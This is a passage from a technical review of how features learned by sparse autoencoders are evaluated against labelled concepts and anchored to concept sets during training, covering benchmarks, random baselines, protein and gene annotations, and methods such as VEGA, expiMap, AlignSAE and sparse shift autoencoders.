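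Wang and colleagues also trained ordered SAEs from the same seed on two different collections of text, using the small model Pythia-70M. The mean cosine similarity between them was about 0.8 over the whole dictionary, much higher than with different seeds. They suspect that the later atoms had hardly moved from their common starting point, in which case much of this agreement existed before training.

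## Matching learned features to known concepts after training

An SAE feature can recur in every training run without corresponding to anything a person would recognise. Checking whether it does requires labelled examples, such as texts marked as French or not French. Concept matching searches the trained SAE for the feature that best predicts these labels.

### From labels to a score

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are French. We choose a feature and a threshold, and count a text as French if the feature's activation exceeds the threshold. One feature might give these results (the numbers are made up):

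| Threshold | French texts found | Other texts found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 105 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 85 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

For this feature, a threshold of 2 is best. We repeat the search for every other feature, keep the feature and threshold with the highest F1, and apply both unchanged to new texts. We report the F1 on those new texts.

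The new texts are necessary because the search tries so many features that some can appear to match the concept by chance. Suppose half of 1,000 examples contain the concept, and 16,384 features unrelated to it are each active on a random half of the examples. A single feature's accuracy is 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, but the best feature will be about four standard deviations above the average, at 56%. With only 100 examples, the best would reach about 70%. In either case, the same feature would be about 50% accurate on new examples. Chance raises the best accuracy less when features are rare. If each were active on 1% of the 1,000 examples, the best would reach just over 51%.

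F1 also depends on how common the concept is. A detector that is always active has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the concept's frequency. Its F1 is 0.67 if half the examples have the concept, but only 0.02 if 1% do. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore worse than this trivial detector's score in the first case, but much better in the second.

### Tests with a known answer

Labels are easiest to get where rules define the concepts. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small language models that predict moves in chess and Othello. The models' only input is lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that their activations contain the position on the board. A program can compute the true position after every move, which gives 768 yes-or-no concepts for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares),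 such as "there is a knight on f3".

Their coverage score applies the matching procedure to a whole catalogue G of concepts:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(feature, threshold; concept)

The sum is over the concepts, and the maximum is over all features and, for each feature, ten thresholds between 0 and 90% of its highest activation. Coverage is 1 if every concept has a feature that detects it perfectly.

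A feature that responds to a particular arrangement of several pieces would do badly on this score because it misses most positions with a knight on f3. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues therefore also tried to reconstruct the board. In 1,000 games, they identified all features that indicated a concept with a precision of at least 0.95. In 1,000 other games, they predicted the concept whenever any of these features was active. This second score also counts concepts that are spread over many features. Both scores still depend on the researchers' catalogue of concepts, and a network may use different concepts to represent the position.

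Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a language task instead. The next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary", and the answer depends on a few known attributes, such as the names and their order. They computed a dictionary from labels for these attributes and used it as a standard for judging SAEs. The SAEs had two characteristic faults: a strong feature could hide a weaker one (occlusion), and a single attribute could split into many features (oversplitting). The drawback is that someone must first understand the task in detail.

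Artificial activations allow a stricter test because both the labels and the true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active units per batch of inputs instead of per input, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained 67% of the variance.

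### SAEBench and its noise

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard collection of tests for SAEs trained on language models. It applies eight tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The concept test, sparse probing, has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five collections of text, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography or a document's language. For each task, *SAEBench* uses 4,000 training examples to find the k features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. It then fits a logistic regression to these features and measures the regression's accuracy on 1,000 other examples.

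Every SAE scored higher than single coordinates of the activations, which reached 0.65 on the same test at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. Differences between the SAEs were small, some smaller than the noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests five times on one public SAE for the same layer, changing only the random seed of the test. With one feature per concept, the average accuracy was 0.722, and two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. A newer version of the benchmark, with 113 tasks, reduces this margin to 0.004.

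Chanin also checked the tests on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, using 35 SAEs with 4,096 units each. With one feature per concept, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the similarity between the learned and true atoms. For features that the SAEs had no room for, the correlation was 0.01, as it should be. But with 16 features per concept, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although the SAEs' average cosines with the true atoms ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore detect concepts almost perfectly with atoms that point well away from the true directions.

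Three other tests in SAEBench change the features instead of just reading them:

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender. It switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much the confusion decreases.
- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features for one class, such as "nurse", and checks that the classifier for this class gets worse while those for other classes do not.
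- RAVEL copies selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The language model should then place Paris in Japan but still expect its people to speak French.

The first two tests have serious problems, and Chanin recommends against using either. Chanin found that when the tests switch off 500 features, their scores fall as an SAE trains, so an untrained SAE looks better than a trained one. In the artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked an SAE with exactly the right atoms and codes below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even when it switched off only ten features.

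### How well random features do

Testing on held-out examples guards against matches that arise by chance in one sample, but a feature may also predict a concept on new data without being a unit that the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues measured the extent of this problem by training SAEs with some parts fixed at, or kept near, their random starting values. In one version, the atoms stayed at their random starting directions and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder directions stayed random and training adjusted only the activation thresholds and the atoms. In a third, the atoms could learn, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

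A BatchTopK SAE with fixed random atoms, tested on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B with 225 active units, reached an accuracy of 0.70 in sparse probing with one feature, the same as a fully trained SAE. With a random encoder, accuracy was 0.65, the same as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues found for single coordinates. On RAVEL, the SAE whose atoms stayed near their random starting values did as well as the trained SAE or better, but the one with fixed random atoms did clearly worse.

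Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary alone can inflate probing scores, because some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with any concept. This explanation best fits the result for the random encoder. When the atoms were random and fixed, the encoder could still learn when each unit should be active, which is all that sparse probing measures. The score of 0.70 in that case therefore shows that a good match gives little information about the atom. This matters for anyone who wants to add the atom to a model's activations to change the model's behaviour.

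Automatic descriptions are an even weaker check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models, trained networks scored higher. Scores were near chance only for a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random input vector.

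In the random networks, most of each feature's activity came from one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and a random network passes on enough information about its input to produce many such features. A feature's description can therefore be correct without revealing anything about what the network has learned. Recurrence is a better guide to what it has learned, as the GPT-2 experiments showed.

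Some labelled concepts also distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The text of a game doesn't list which squares are occupied, so a feature that responds only to a token cannot reliably detect a knight on f3.

### Database annotations in biological models

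Biology has large catalogues of concepts that experts compiled for other purposes. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. The SAEs expanded the 320 neurons in each of the model's six layers to 10,420 features. Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and structural motifs, and counted a match if F1 exceeded 0.5 on both a validation set and a held-out set. Requiring a match on the held-out set helps rule out chance matches among the 4.5 million pairs of features and concepts in each layer.

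Simon and Zou adjusted F1 because features are often much more specific than annotations. One feature was active at two positions in a type of protein domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. It had perfect precision, but its recall was 0.011 when they counted amino acids, so its F1 was about 0.02. They therefore calculated recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. This raised both recall and F1 to 1. The adjustment is sensible, but it means a match doesn't show that the feature covers the annotated region.

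| | Neurons | SAE features | SAE on a model with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 320 | 10,420 | |
| Most units with a match in any layer | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Distinct concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

The last column is the best evidence in the study. With shuffled weights, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched single types of amino acid, which are this model's tokens. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern in language.

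The comparison with neurons is less striking after accounting for the SAE having 33 times as many units. In the best layers, 24% of features and 14% of neurons had matches. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) compares models that analyse tissue images, using sets of genes that indicate a cell's identity as concepts. Since a model with more features has more chances to match, the benchmark first clusters each model's features into the same number of groups.

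*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) matched features to pathway databases, including the KEGG and Reactome lists that researchers also use as priors for factor models. It covers more than 107,000 features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on single-cell gene activity. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of features had an annotation in at least one of five databases. But the study found little sign that the models had learned which genes regulate which others. Genes in one pathway tend to be active together, so a feature can match the pathway just by tracking this correlation. Labelling a factor after training by the gene sets among its large loadings has the same limitation.

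### One concept, many features

Matching a concept only to its best feature doesn't show how the SAE divides the concept. Suppose an SAE has separate features for French, Spanish and Italian, the concept is "Romance language", and the Romance texts are split equally among the three. Each feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of one third, so the best F1 is 0.5. Together, the three features would have an F1 of 1. In Chanin's tests of the public Gemma SAE, accuracy rose from 0.722 with one feature to 0.852 with five. Part of this gain may come from averaging several imperfect detectors, but the concepts clearly weren't confined to single features.

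SAEBench has a separate test for absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. It uses the first letters of words. A classifier trained on the network's activations gives the direction for, say, "starts with S". For each word, the test compares how much different features contribute along this direction:

absorption = (contribution of other features) / (contribution of other and main features)

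If the main feature for "S" contributes 0.2 for the word "Saturn" and other features contribute 0.6, the absorption score is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. The test counts an additional feature as a main feature if including it raises F1 by more than 0.03, so that an ordinary split into capital and small letters does not count as absorption. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries for every SAE type except Matryoshka SAEs, which were only slightly affected.

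Several features can also match the same concept without representing the same thing. Simon and Zou describe three features that matched a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. All three passed the threshold of 0.5, but only the first is specific to this family. The other two respond to similar barrels in many proteins, so "barrel" would be a better name for them.

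Most learned features never get a label. Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20% of the features in InterPLM, and SAEBench's 35 tasks can test only a tiny part of an SAE with 65,000 units. A missing match is weak evidence against a feature, because the catalogue may lack the right concept. For example, Simon and Zou found a cluster of features with no Swiss-Prot label that all responded to the same family of enzymes.

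### Searching for concepts nobody listed

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are most useful for such unlisted concepts. It reviews two large studies in which SAEs did badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers on 113 tasks and found that those using SAE features did no better than those using the network's activations directly, even with few examples or wrong labels. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts and found that simple methods beat SAEs at detecting them, and that prompting beat SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept.

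In all these tasks, the researcher knows the concept beforehand. An SAE's reconstruction contains only information already in the original activations, so a classifier trained on those activations with enough labels should do at least as well as one trained on the reconstruction. But researchers cannot train a classifier for a concept that nobody has thought of.

Peng, Movva and colleagues describe using SAEs to find out which headlines attract readers. Researchers train an SAE on headlines, select the features that predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. They then label the headlines afresh using these descriptions and test whether the described concepts predict clicks. In work by Movva and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models or prompting a language model. In another example, a model had written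 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

The case for using SAE features as a source of hypotheses depends on this later check. An unreliable feature makes a bad detector, but a bad hypothesis only wastes some effort, because testing it on fresh labels will show that it is false. Once someone has written down the concept, the feature itself no longer matters. However, the check cannot find concepts that the SAE missed. Two SAEs may share only a minority of their features, so a second training run could suggest different hypotheses. That is acceptable for someone who wants ideas about headlines, but not for an auditor who wants a complete list of the concepts behind a model's decisions.

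Others have drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the same negative results, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues consider two objections to their own view. The first is that the most important problems, such as steering a model, involve known concepts. They answer that many questions in auditing, medicine and social science do not. The second is that their division is too neat, because SAEs have sometimes worked well with known concepts. They largely accept this and say they do not mean to rule out such uses. Neither objection addresses the random baselines. If an SAE with random atoms generated equally good hypotheses, the method would still be useful, but its success would not be evidence that SAEs find the network's own features.

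### Uniqueness and concept match together

Sixteen of the studies discussed so far compared separately trained SAEs, matched features of real networks to labelled concepts, or did both. The table counts only the experiments described here, and the sample is not systematic.

| Checks | Number | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | Nelson and colleagues; Peng and colleagues; *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* |
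| Only a comparison of SAEs | 5 | Chen and colleagues; Leask and colleagues; Paulo and Belrose; Song and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Only a concept match | 8 | Chanin; Karvonen, Rager and colleagues; Karvonen, Wright and colleagues; Korznikov and colleagues; Makelov, Lange and Nanda; Simon and Zou; *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models*; *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* |

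Chanin and Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs from several seeds, but they compared the scores, not the features. Even the three studies in the first row mostly report the two checks separately. Peng and colleagues came closest to combining them when they tracked the features for words beginning with "a" across SAEs of different sizes. A direct test would find the best feature for each concept in several independent runs, then measure how similar those features are across runs.

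Concept scores probably cannot replace such a test, because Nelson and colleagues' four designs detected known concepts almost equally well but differed widely in how many active atoms two runs shared.

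## Anchoring neural network features to concept sets during training

Searching a trained SAE's features for a concept can fail because the SAE has no feature for it. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 units on the image model CLIP, using ImageNet photographs. An automatic labelling tool found units for 96% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but for only 73% and 55% of two larger lists of ImageNet-related concepts. These gaps may be somewhat exaggerated, because the tool gives each unit a single label, so a concept counts as missing if a near-synonym always fits slightly better. Anchoring avoids the search by reserving a feature for each concept during training.

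### Decoders with a mask

Gene lists can go straight into the wiring of a network. Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*, built a variational autoencoder with one hidden unit per gene set. Its encoder is an ordinary deep network, but its decoder is linear:

x̂ = (M ∗ W)z, with every wⱼₖ ≥ 0

The mask M has a 1 where gene j is on the list of unit k and a 0 everywhere else. Training minimises

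reconstruction error + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

where q is the encoder's distribution for the code, and the second term measures its distance from independent standard normal factors. The mask stays fixed, so a unit named after the cell cycle can only affect genes on the cell-cycle list.

Such a mask is a known pattern of zeros in the loading matrix, so it excludes most rotations, but it cannot separate two units with the same gene list. Seninge and colleagues also add a few units without a mask, preferably no more than 16, to explain genes that no list covers. Because these units have no zeros, the mask does not fix their axes relative to each other.

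When gene sets overlap, training may arbitrarily pick one of several similar sets and leave the others unused, because the normal prior discourages correlated units. VEGA counters this with dropout, which switches off random units during training and makes several units more likely to carry the same information.

A gene wrongly included in a list does limited harm, because training can set its weight to zero. However, training cannot add a gene that is missing from the list, as Seninge and colleagues acknowledge.

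The model expiMap, which Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases*, offers a soft mask as well. It minimises

average loss per cell + α Σₖ ‖wₖ‖₂ + γ Σ |wⱼₖ|

where the last sum covers only genes that are not on the list of unit k. The first penalty can switch off whole units. The second is equivalent to a Laplace prior on the unlisted genes, which may join if they improve the reconstruction enough. Because the loss is an average over cells, more cells do not weaken a penalty with a fixed γ. In this respect expiMap resembles f-scLVM, while MuVI's prior loses influence as samples accumulate.

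Both models passed a test on information that was not in the mask. In 4,378 cells from early brain organoids, the activity of VEGA's cell-division unit explained 64% of the variance in the expression of MKI67, a standard marker of dividing cells that was not on the unit's gene list. This independently supports the unit's name, though the evidence comes from a single gene.

Lotfollahi and colleagues first trained expiMap on blood cells that included no B cells, leaving out two B-cell gene sets and the sets for interferon, an immune signalling protein. They then added four new units and data that contained B cells and interferon-treated cells. One new unit, tied to a list of B-cell genes, ended up with 84 active genes, of which 66 were on the list and 18 were additions, including nine B-cell markers. The markers came from comparing cell types in the new data, so they show that the added genes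 distinguish B cells but not that they belong to the listed pathway. The other three units had no list, and one of them captured the response to interferon. This is better evidence that the model can find a missing concept, because it had no gene set for interferon.

### Lists of inputs instead of lists of variables

Building a mask requires knowing which variables belong to each concept. Biologists can list genes that take part in cell division, but nobody knows which of GPT-2's 768 activation coordinates belong to "birth city".

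In PLIER's notation, the model is X ≈ WZ, with one column of Z for each observation. A gene set anchors loadings, since it specifies where a column of W may be nonzero. Activations can be anchored with a list of questions about birth cities, which specifies where a row of Z should be nonzero.

A researcher could also fix an atom's direction in advance. For an existing network, however, someone has to find that direction first, usually with labelled inputs. (Archetypal SAEs also constrain their atoms, but they tie them to the training data and not to concepts.)

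### Features bound to labels

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, divide an SAE's code into a few slots s, one for each concept, and a large set of free features f. They first train the SAE in the usual way, then continue with the loss

λ₁‖x − x̂‖² + λ₂‖z‖₁ + λ₃ CE(softmax(s), concept) + λ₄‖corr(s, f)‖² + λ₅ CE(softmax(V(s)), answer)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The third term rewards the slot that matches the label. The fourth penalises correlations between slots and free features, so that the free features do not duplicate the concept. In the last term, a small additional network V predicts the answer to the question from the slots alone.

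Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about 1,000 invented people and six relations, such as birth date, university and employer. They then froze the model and trained SAEs with six slots and 10,000 free features. At layer 6, the right slot was the most active for every test question and for 91% of questions with new wording, such as "alma mater" in place of "university". At layer 0, accuracy on the test questions was 24%, close to the 17% expected by chance. Labels therefore could not create a working slot where the activations did not contain the information in a usable form.

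Labels determine when a slot should be active, but they don't determine its atom, because in 768 dimensions many different directions may separate six kinds of question perfectly. The atom depends on the reconstruction error and on what the free features leave for the slot to explain. Yang and colleagues removed one term of the loss at a time to see how much each contributes. In this table, a swap adds the atom of another relation to GPT-2's activations, and it succeeds if the model then gives the answer for that relation.

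| Training | Right slot, new wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% |
| Without the label term | 17% | 5% |
| Without the correlation term | 69% | 5% |
| Without the answer term | 17% | 72% |

Without the correlation term, the slots still recognised most relations but had little control over the answers. Presumably the free features could reconstruct the relation without the slot's atom, so the atom contributed little. The last row is harder to explain, since the label term alone should have trained the slots to classify the questions. Swaps in that row also needed a strength of 100, compared with 2 for the full method. The 85% figure comes from the tables, while the abstract gives 94.8%.

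Kulkarni and colleagues anchor only what an SAE lacks. They score every unit for how well it matches a concept and how reliably it steers a model's output, delete the units with the lowest combined scores, and freeze the rest. Then they add a small autoencoder with units for the missing concepts and train it with

L = L_r + L_int + L_st

up to the choice of weights. The first term restores the reconstruction, the second ties the new units to the concepts, and the third encourages the new units to steer the output. Average interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. Part of this gain may have nothing to do with anchoring, because deleting the worst units raises an average over units even if nothing replaces them.

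*Concept-SAE* (2025) also places supervised units beside free ones. Its image labels specify whether a concept is present and where it appears.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose the direction first and train the network around it. Their loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ · separation + λ₂(1 − ẑ·v)

where ẑ is the code scaled to length 1 and v is the chosen direction. The separation term spreads the codes apart, and the last term applies only to examples labelled with the concept. The network is a small autoencoder for colours with four or five hidden dimensions, not an SAE. About 83 labels among 96,064 training examples were enough to place red on the first axis in all 60 training runs.

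### What a wrong label does

AlignSAE's label term treats every label as correct. Suppose that 10% of the questions about birth cities are randomly mislabeled "work city". The term is then lowest when the softmax gives "birth city" a probability of 90% and "work city" 10%. The birth-city slot should therefore still exceed the work-city slot, but only by ln 9, or about 2.2.

As with gene lists, systematic errors do more harm than random ones. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other five relations, the name moves to the wrong slot only when more than five sixths of all labels are wrong. If they all point to the same relation, just over half is enough. Errors can also depend on the input. For example, if every question containing the word "born" has the wrong label, the encoder can learn the word and reproduce the error perfectly. More data with the same errors would not help, because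 each new example adds a label term to the loss along with its reconstruction term.

A Bayesian SAE could allow for errors in the labels. By analogy with MuVI, it could put a wide prior on a feature's code entry for inputs with the label and a narrow prior for other inputs, so that strong evidence in the activations could override a label. None of the label-anchored methods described here does this, but they are only a few recent examples. They were not chosen through a systematic search for Bayesian SAEs with noisy concept sets, so such a model may well exist.

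The same caution applies to tests with deliberately corrupted labels. Fraser and Wielopolski assigned their labels at random during training, so the same colour could be labelled "red" in one batch and not in another. They describe the method as robust to label noise, but their main results do not show how it performs as the share of wrong labels grows.

### Pairs that differ in a few concepts

Labels become less important if the data come in suitable pairs. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, take two texts that differ in a few unknown concepts and subtract their activations. Everything that the texts share cancels out. If activations are linear in the concepts, the difference is δ = Wd, where d lists how much each concept changed. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns an encoder r and a decoder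 q, both linear apart from offsets, by minimising

E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β

where ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries. In practice, Joshi and colleagues replace this count with the sum of absolute values.

Their theorem assumes that β equals the true average number of changes, and that

- the directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent;
- the changes span all of these directions;
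- for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include changes in every other concept;
- the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The SSAE then recovers each concept's direction up to order, sign and scale. The proof first shows that the best solution must reconstruct every difference exactly, so it can only be an invertible mixture of the true changes. Any mixture other than a reordering and rescaling would have more nonzero entries on average, which would violate the constraint.

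With three concepts, it is enough for each pair to differ in two of them, provided that all three two-concept combinations occur across the pairs, so no pair needs to differ in just one concept.

Pairs can also resolve the ambiguity between "noun" and "country", which ordinary sparse codes cannot resolve. If "Canada" and "table" are nouns to the same degree, "noun" cancels in their difference. An atom for "country" that contained some of "noun" would then need a second active unit to correct it, making the code less sparse. However, an SSAE with this guarantee can have at most as many changing concepts as activation dimensions, so it cannot be overcomplete.

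Yes-or-no concepts don't meet the condition that changes be continuous. Suppose that language and gender each change by exactly +1 or −1. If both change, their sum or their difference is zero, so the 45-degree rotation uses one active unit instead of the two used by the true directions. If only one changes, the rotation uses two active units instead of one. The rotation is therefore sparser on average whenever both concepts change in more than half of the pairs, even if the other conditions hold.

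Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs on the final layer of Gemma-2 2B. The table gives the mean correlation between concept labels and the best-matching learned features, where 1 is a perfect score. Gemma Scope is a public collection of ordinary SAEs, and the linear probe is a classifier trained on the labels.

| Pairs | SSAE | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changing at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
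| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Bias in Bios (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The first row fits the theory well, since an ordinary SAE should have the most trouble with correlated concepts. On the four realistic data sets, the advantage over Gemma Scope is small in two cases, and the probe always does better. The theorem also doesn't cover these experiments, because the SSAEs had as many units as the activations have dimensions, probably far more than the number of changing concepts. Joshi and colleagues found that with extra units, the correlation with the labels dropped substantially while steering became more accurate.

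Sparsity identifies the directions here, but the researcher still has to match the features to labels afterwards. The researcher's choice of pairs also influences which concepts the SSAE can find.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What determines the direction | What determines the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEGA | Gene lists | Zeros in the mask | The mask |
| expiMap, soft mask | Gene lists | Penalties on unlisted genes | The mask, unless the content drifts |
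| AlignSAE | A label for each input | Reconstruction and low correlation with free features | The labels |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | A direction and a few labels | The researcher's choice | The labels |
| SSAE | Pairs of inputs | Sparsity of the changes | A match after training |

### Does the network use the concept?

The main objection to anchoring is that it can impose a concept on a network that does not use it. A classifier can often read information from activations even if the rest of the network does not use that information, and a slot trained on labels is partly such a classifier. Yang and colleagues concede that their one-to-one mapping comes from the supervision and does not necessarily reflect how GPT-2 organises its knowledge.

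The objection is weaker for Fraser and Wielopolski's autoencoder because the anchor shapes the network itself during training, so the decoder has to use the anchored representation. An SAE is attached to an existing network, which may not use the anchored features.

AlignSAE's swap test checks whether adding an atom to GPT-2's activations changes which fact the model gives. The researchers ask for a person's birth date while adding the atom for "university", and the swap counts as a success only if GPT-2 names that person's university. An atom that merely made university names more likely would usually produce the wrong one, so the 85% success rate is good evidence that later layers respond to the atom as a request for that fact. Of the failures, 75% were still answers of the right kind. But the result depends on the strength of the intervention, with success at 54% for a strength of 1 and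 23% for a strength of 10. The test also doesn't show whether GPT-2 relies on the same direction when nobody intervenes.

Removing a concept is another way to test anchoring. When Fraser and Wielopolski removed the red component from the codes of their colour network, the error for red rose from 0 to 0.28, while lime and purple were unaffected. Permanently deleting the weights of the red dimension damaged cyan as much as red, which suggests that cyan, the opposite colour, had occupied the other end of the same axis. Anchoring a concept to a dimension therefore does not by itself keep other concepts out. In a version that pushed all other colours away from that dimension, deleting the weights produced an error of 0.34 for red and none for cyan. These figures come from the most selective of the best runs, and the effect of deleting weights varied considerably between runs.

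*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) proposes a check that needs no intervention on the network. The check compares images that differ in exactly one concept and tests whether the matched feature changes in the right direction while other features stay the same. It would catch an anchored "beard" feature that actually responds to men's faces, if the images differ only in the beard. It does not test how the network uses the feature.

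Withholding some concepts from the anchors tests whether the free features can recover them, as expiMap did with interferon. A stricter test for SAEs would anchor half of the known concepts and look for the other half among the free features. If the free features recovered the withheld concepts with atoms similar to those from anchored training, the SAE would probably learn those directions from the data even without anchors. The labels might be imposing the concepts if they appeared only when labelled.

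If free features still carry a concept after its slot has been switched off, they duplicate the slot. AlignSAE's correlation term reduces the risk of duplication, but features with low correlation can still depend on each other in more complicated ways.

Agreement across training runs has to be interpreted differently when features are anchored. Red appeared on the first axis in all 60 colour networks because the loss put it there, so this agreement is not evidence that red is a natural unit. For an SAE with labelled slots, comparing the atoms of the same slot across runs is more informative, and it requires no matching algorithm because the labels already fix the order.
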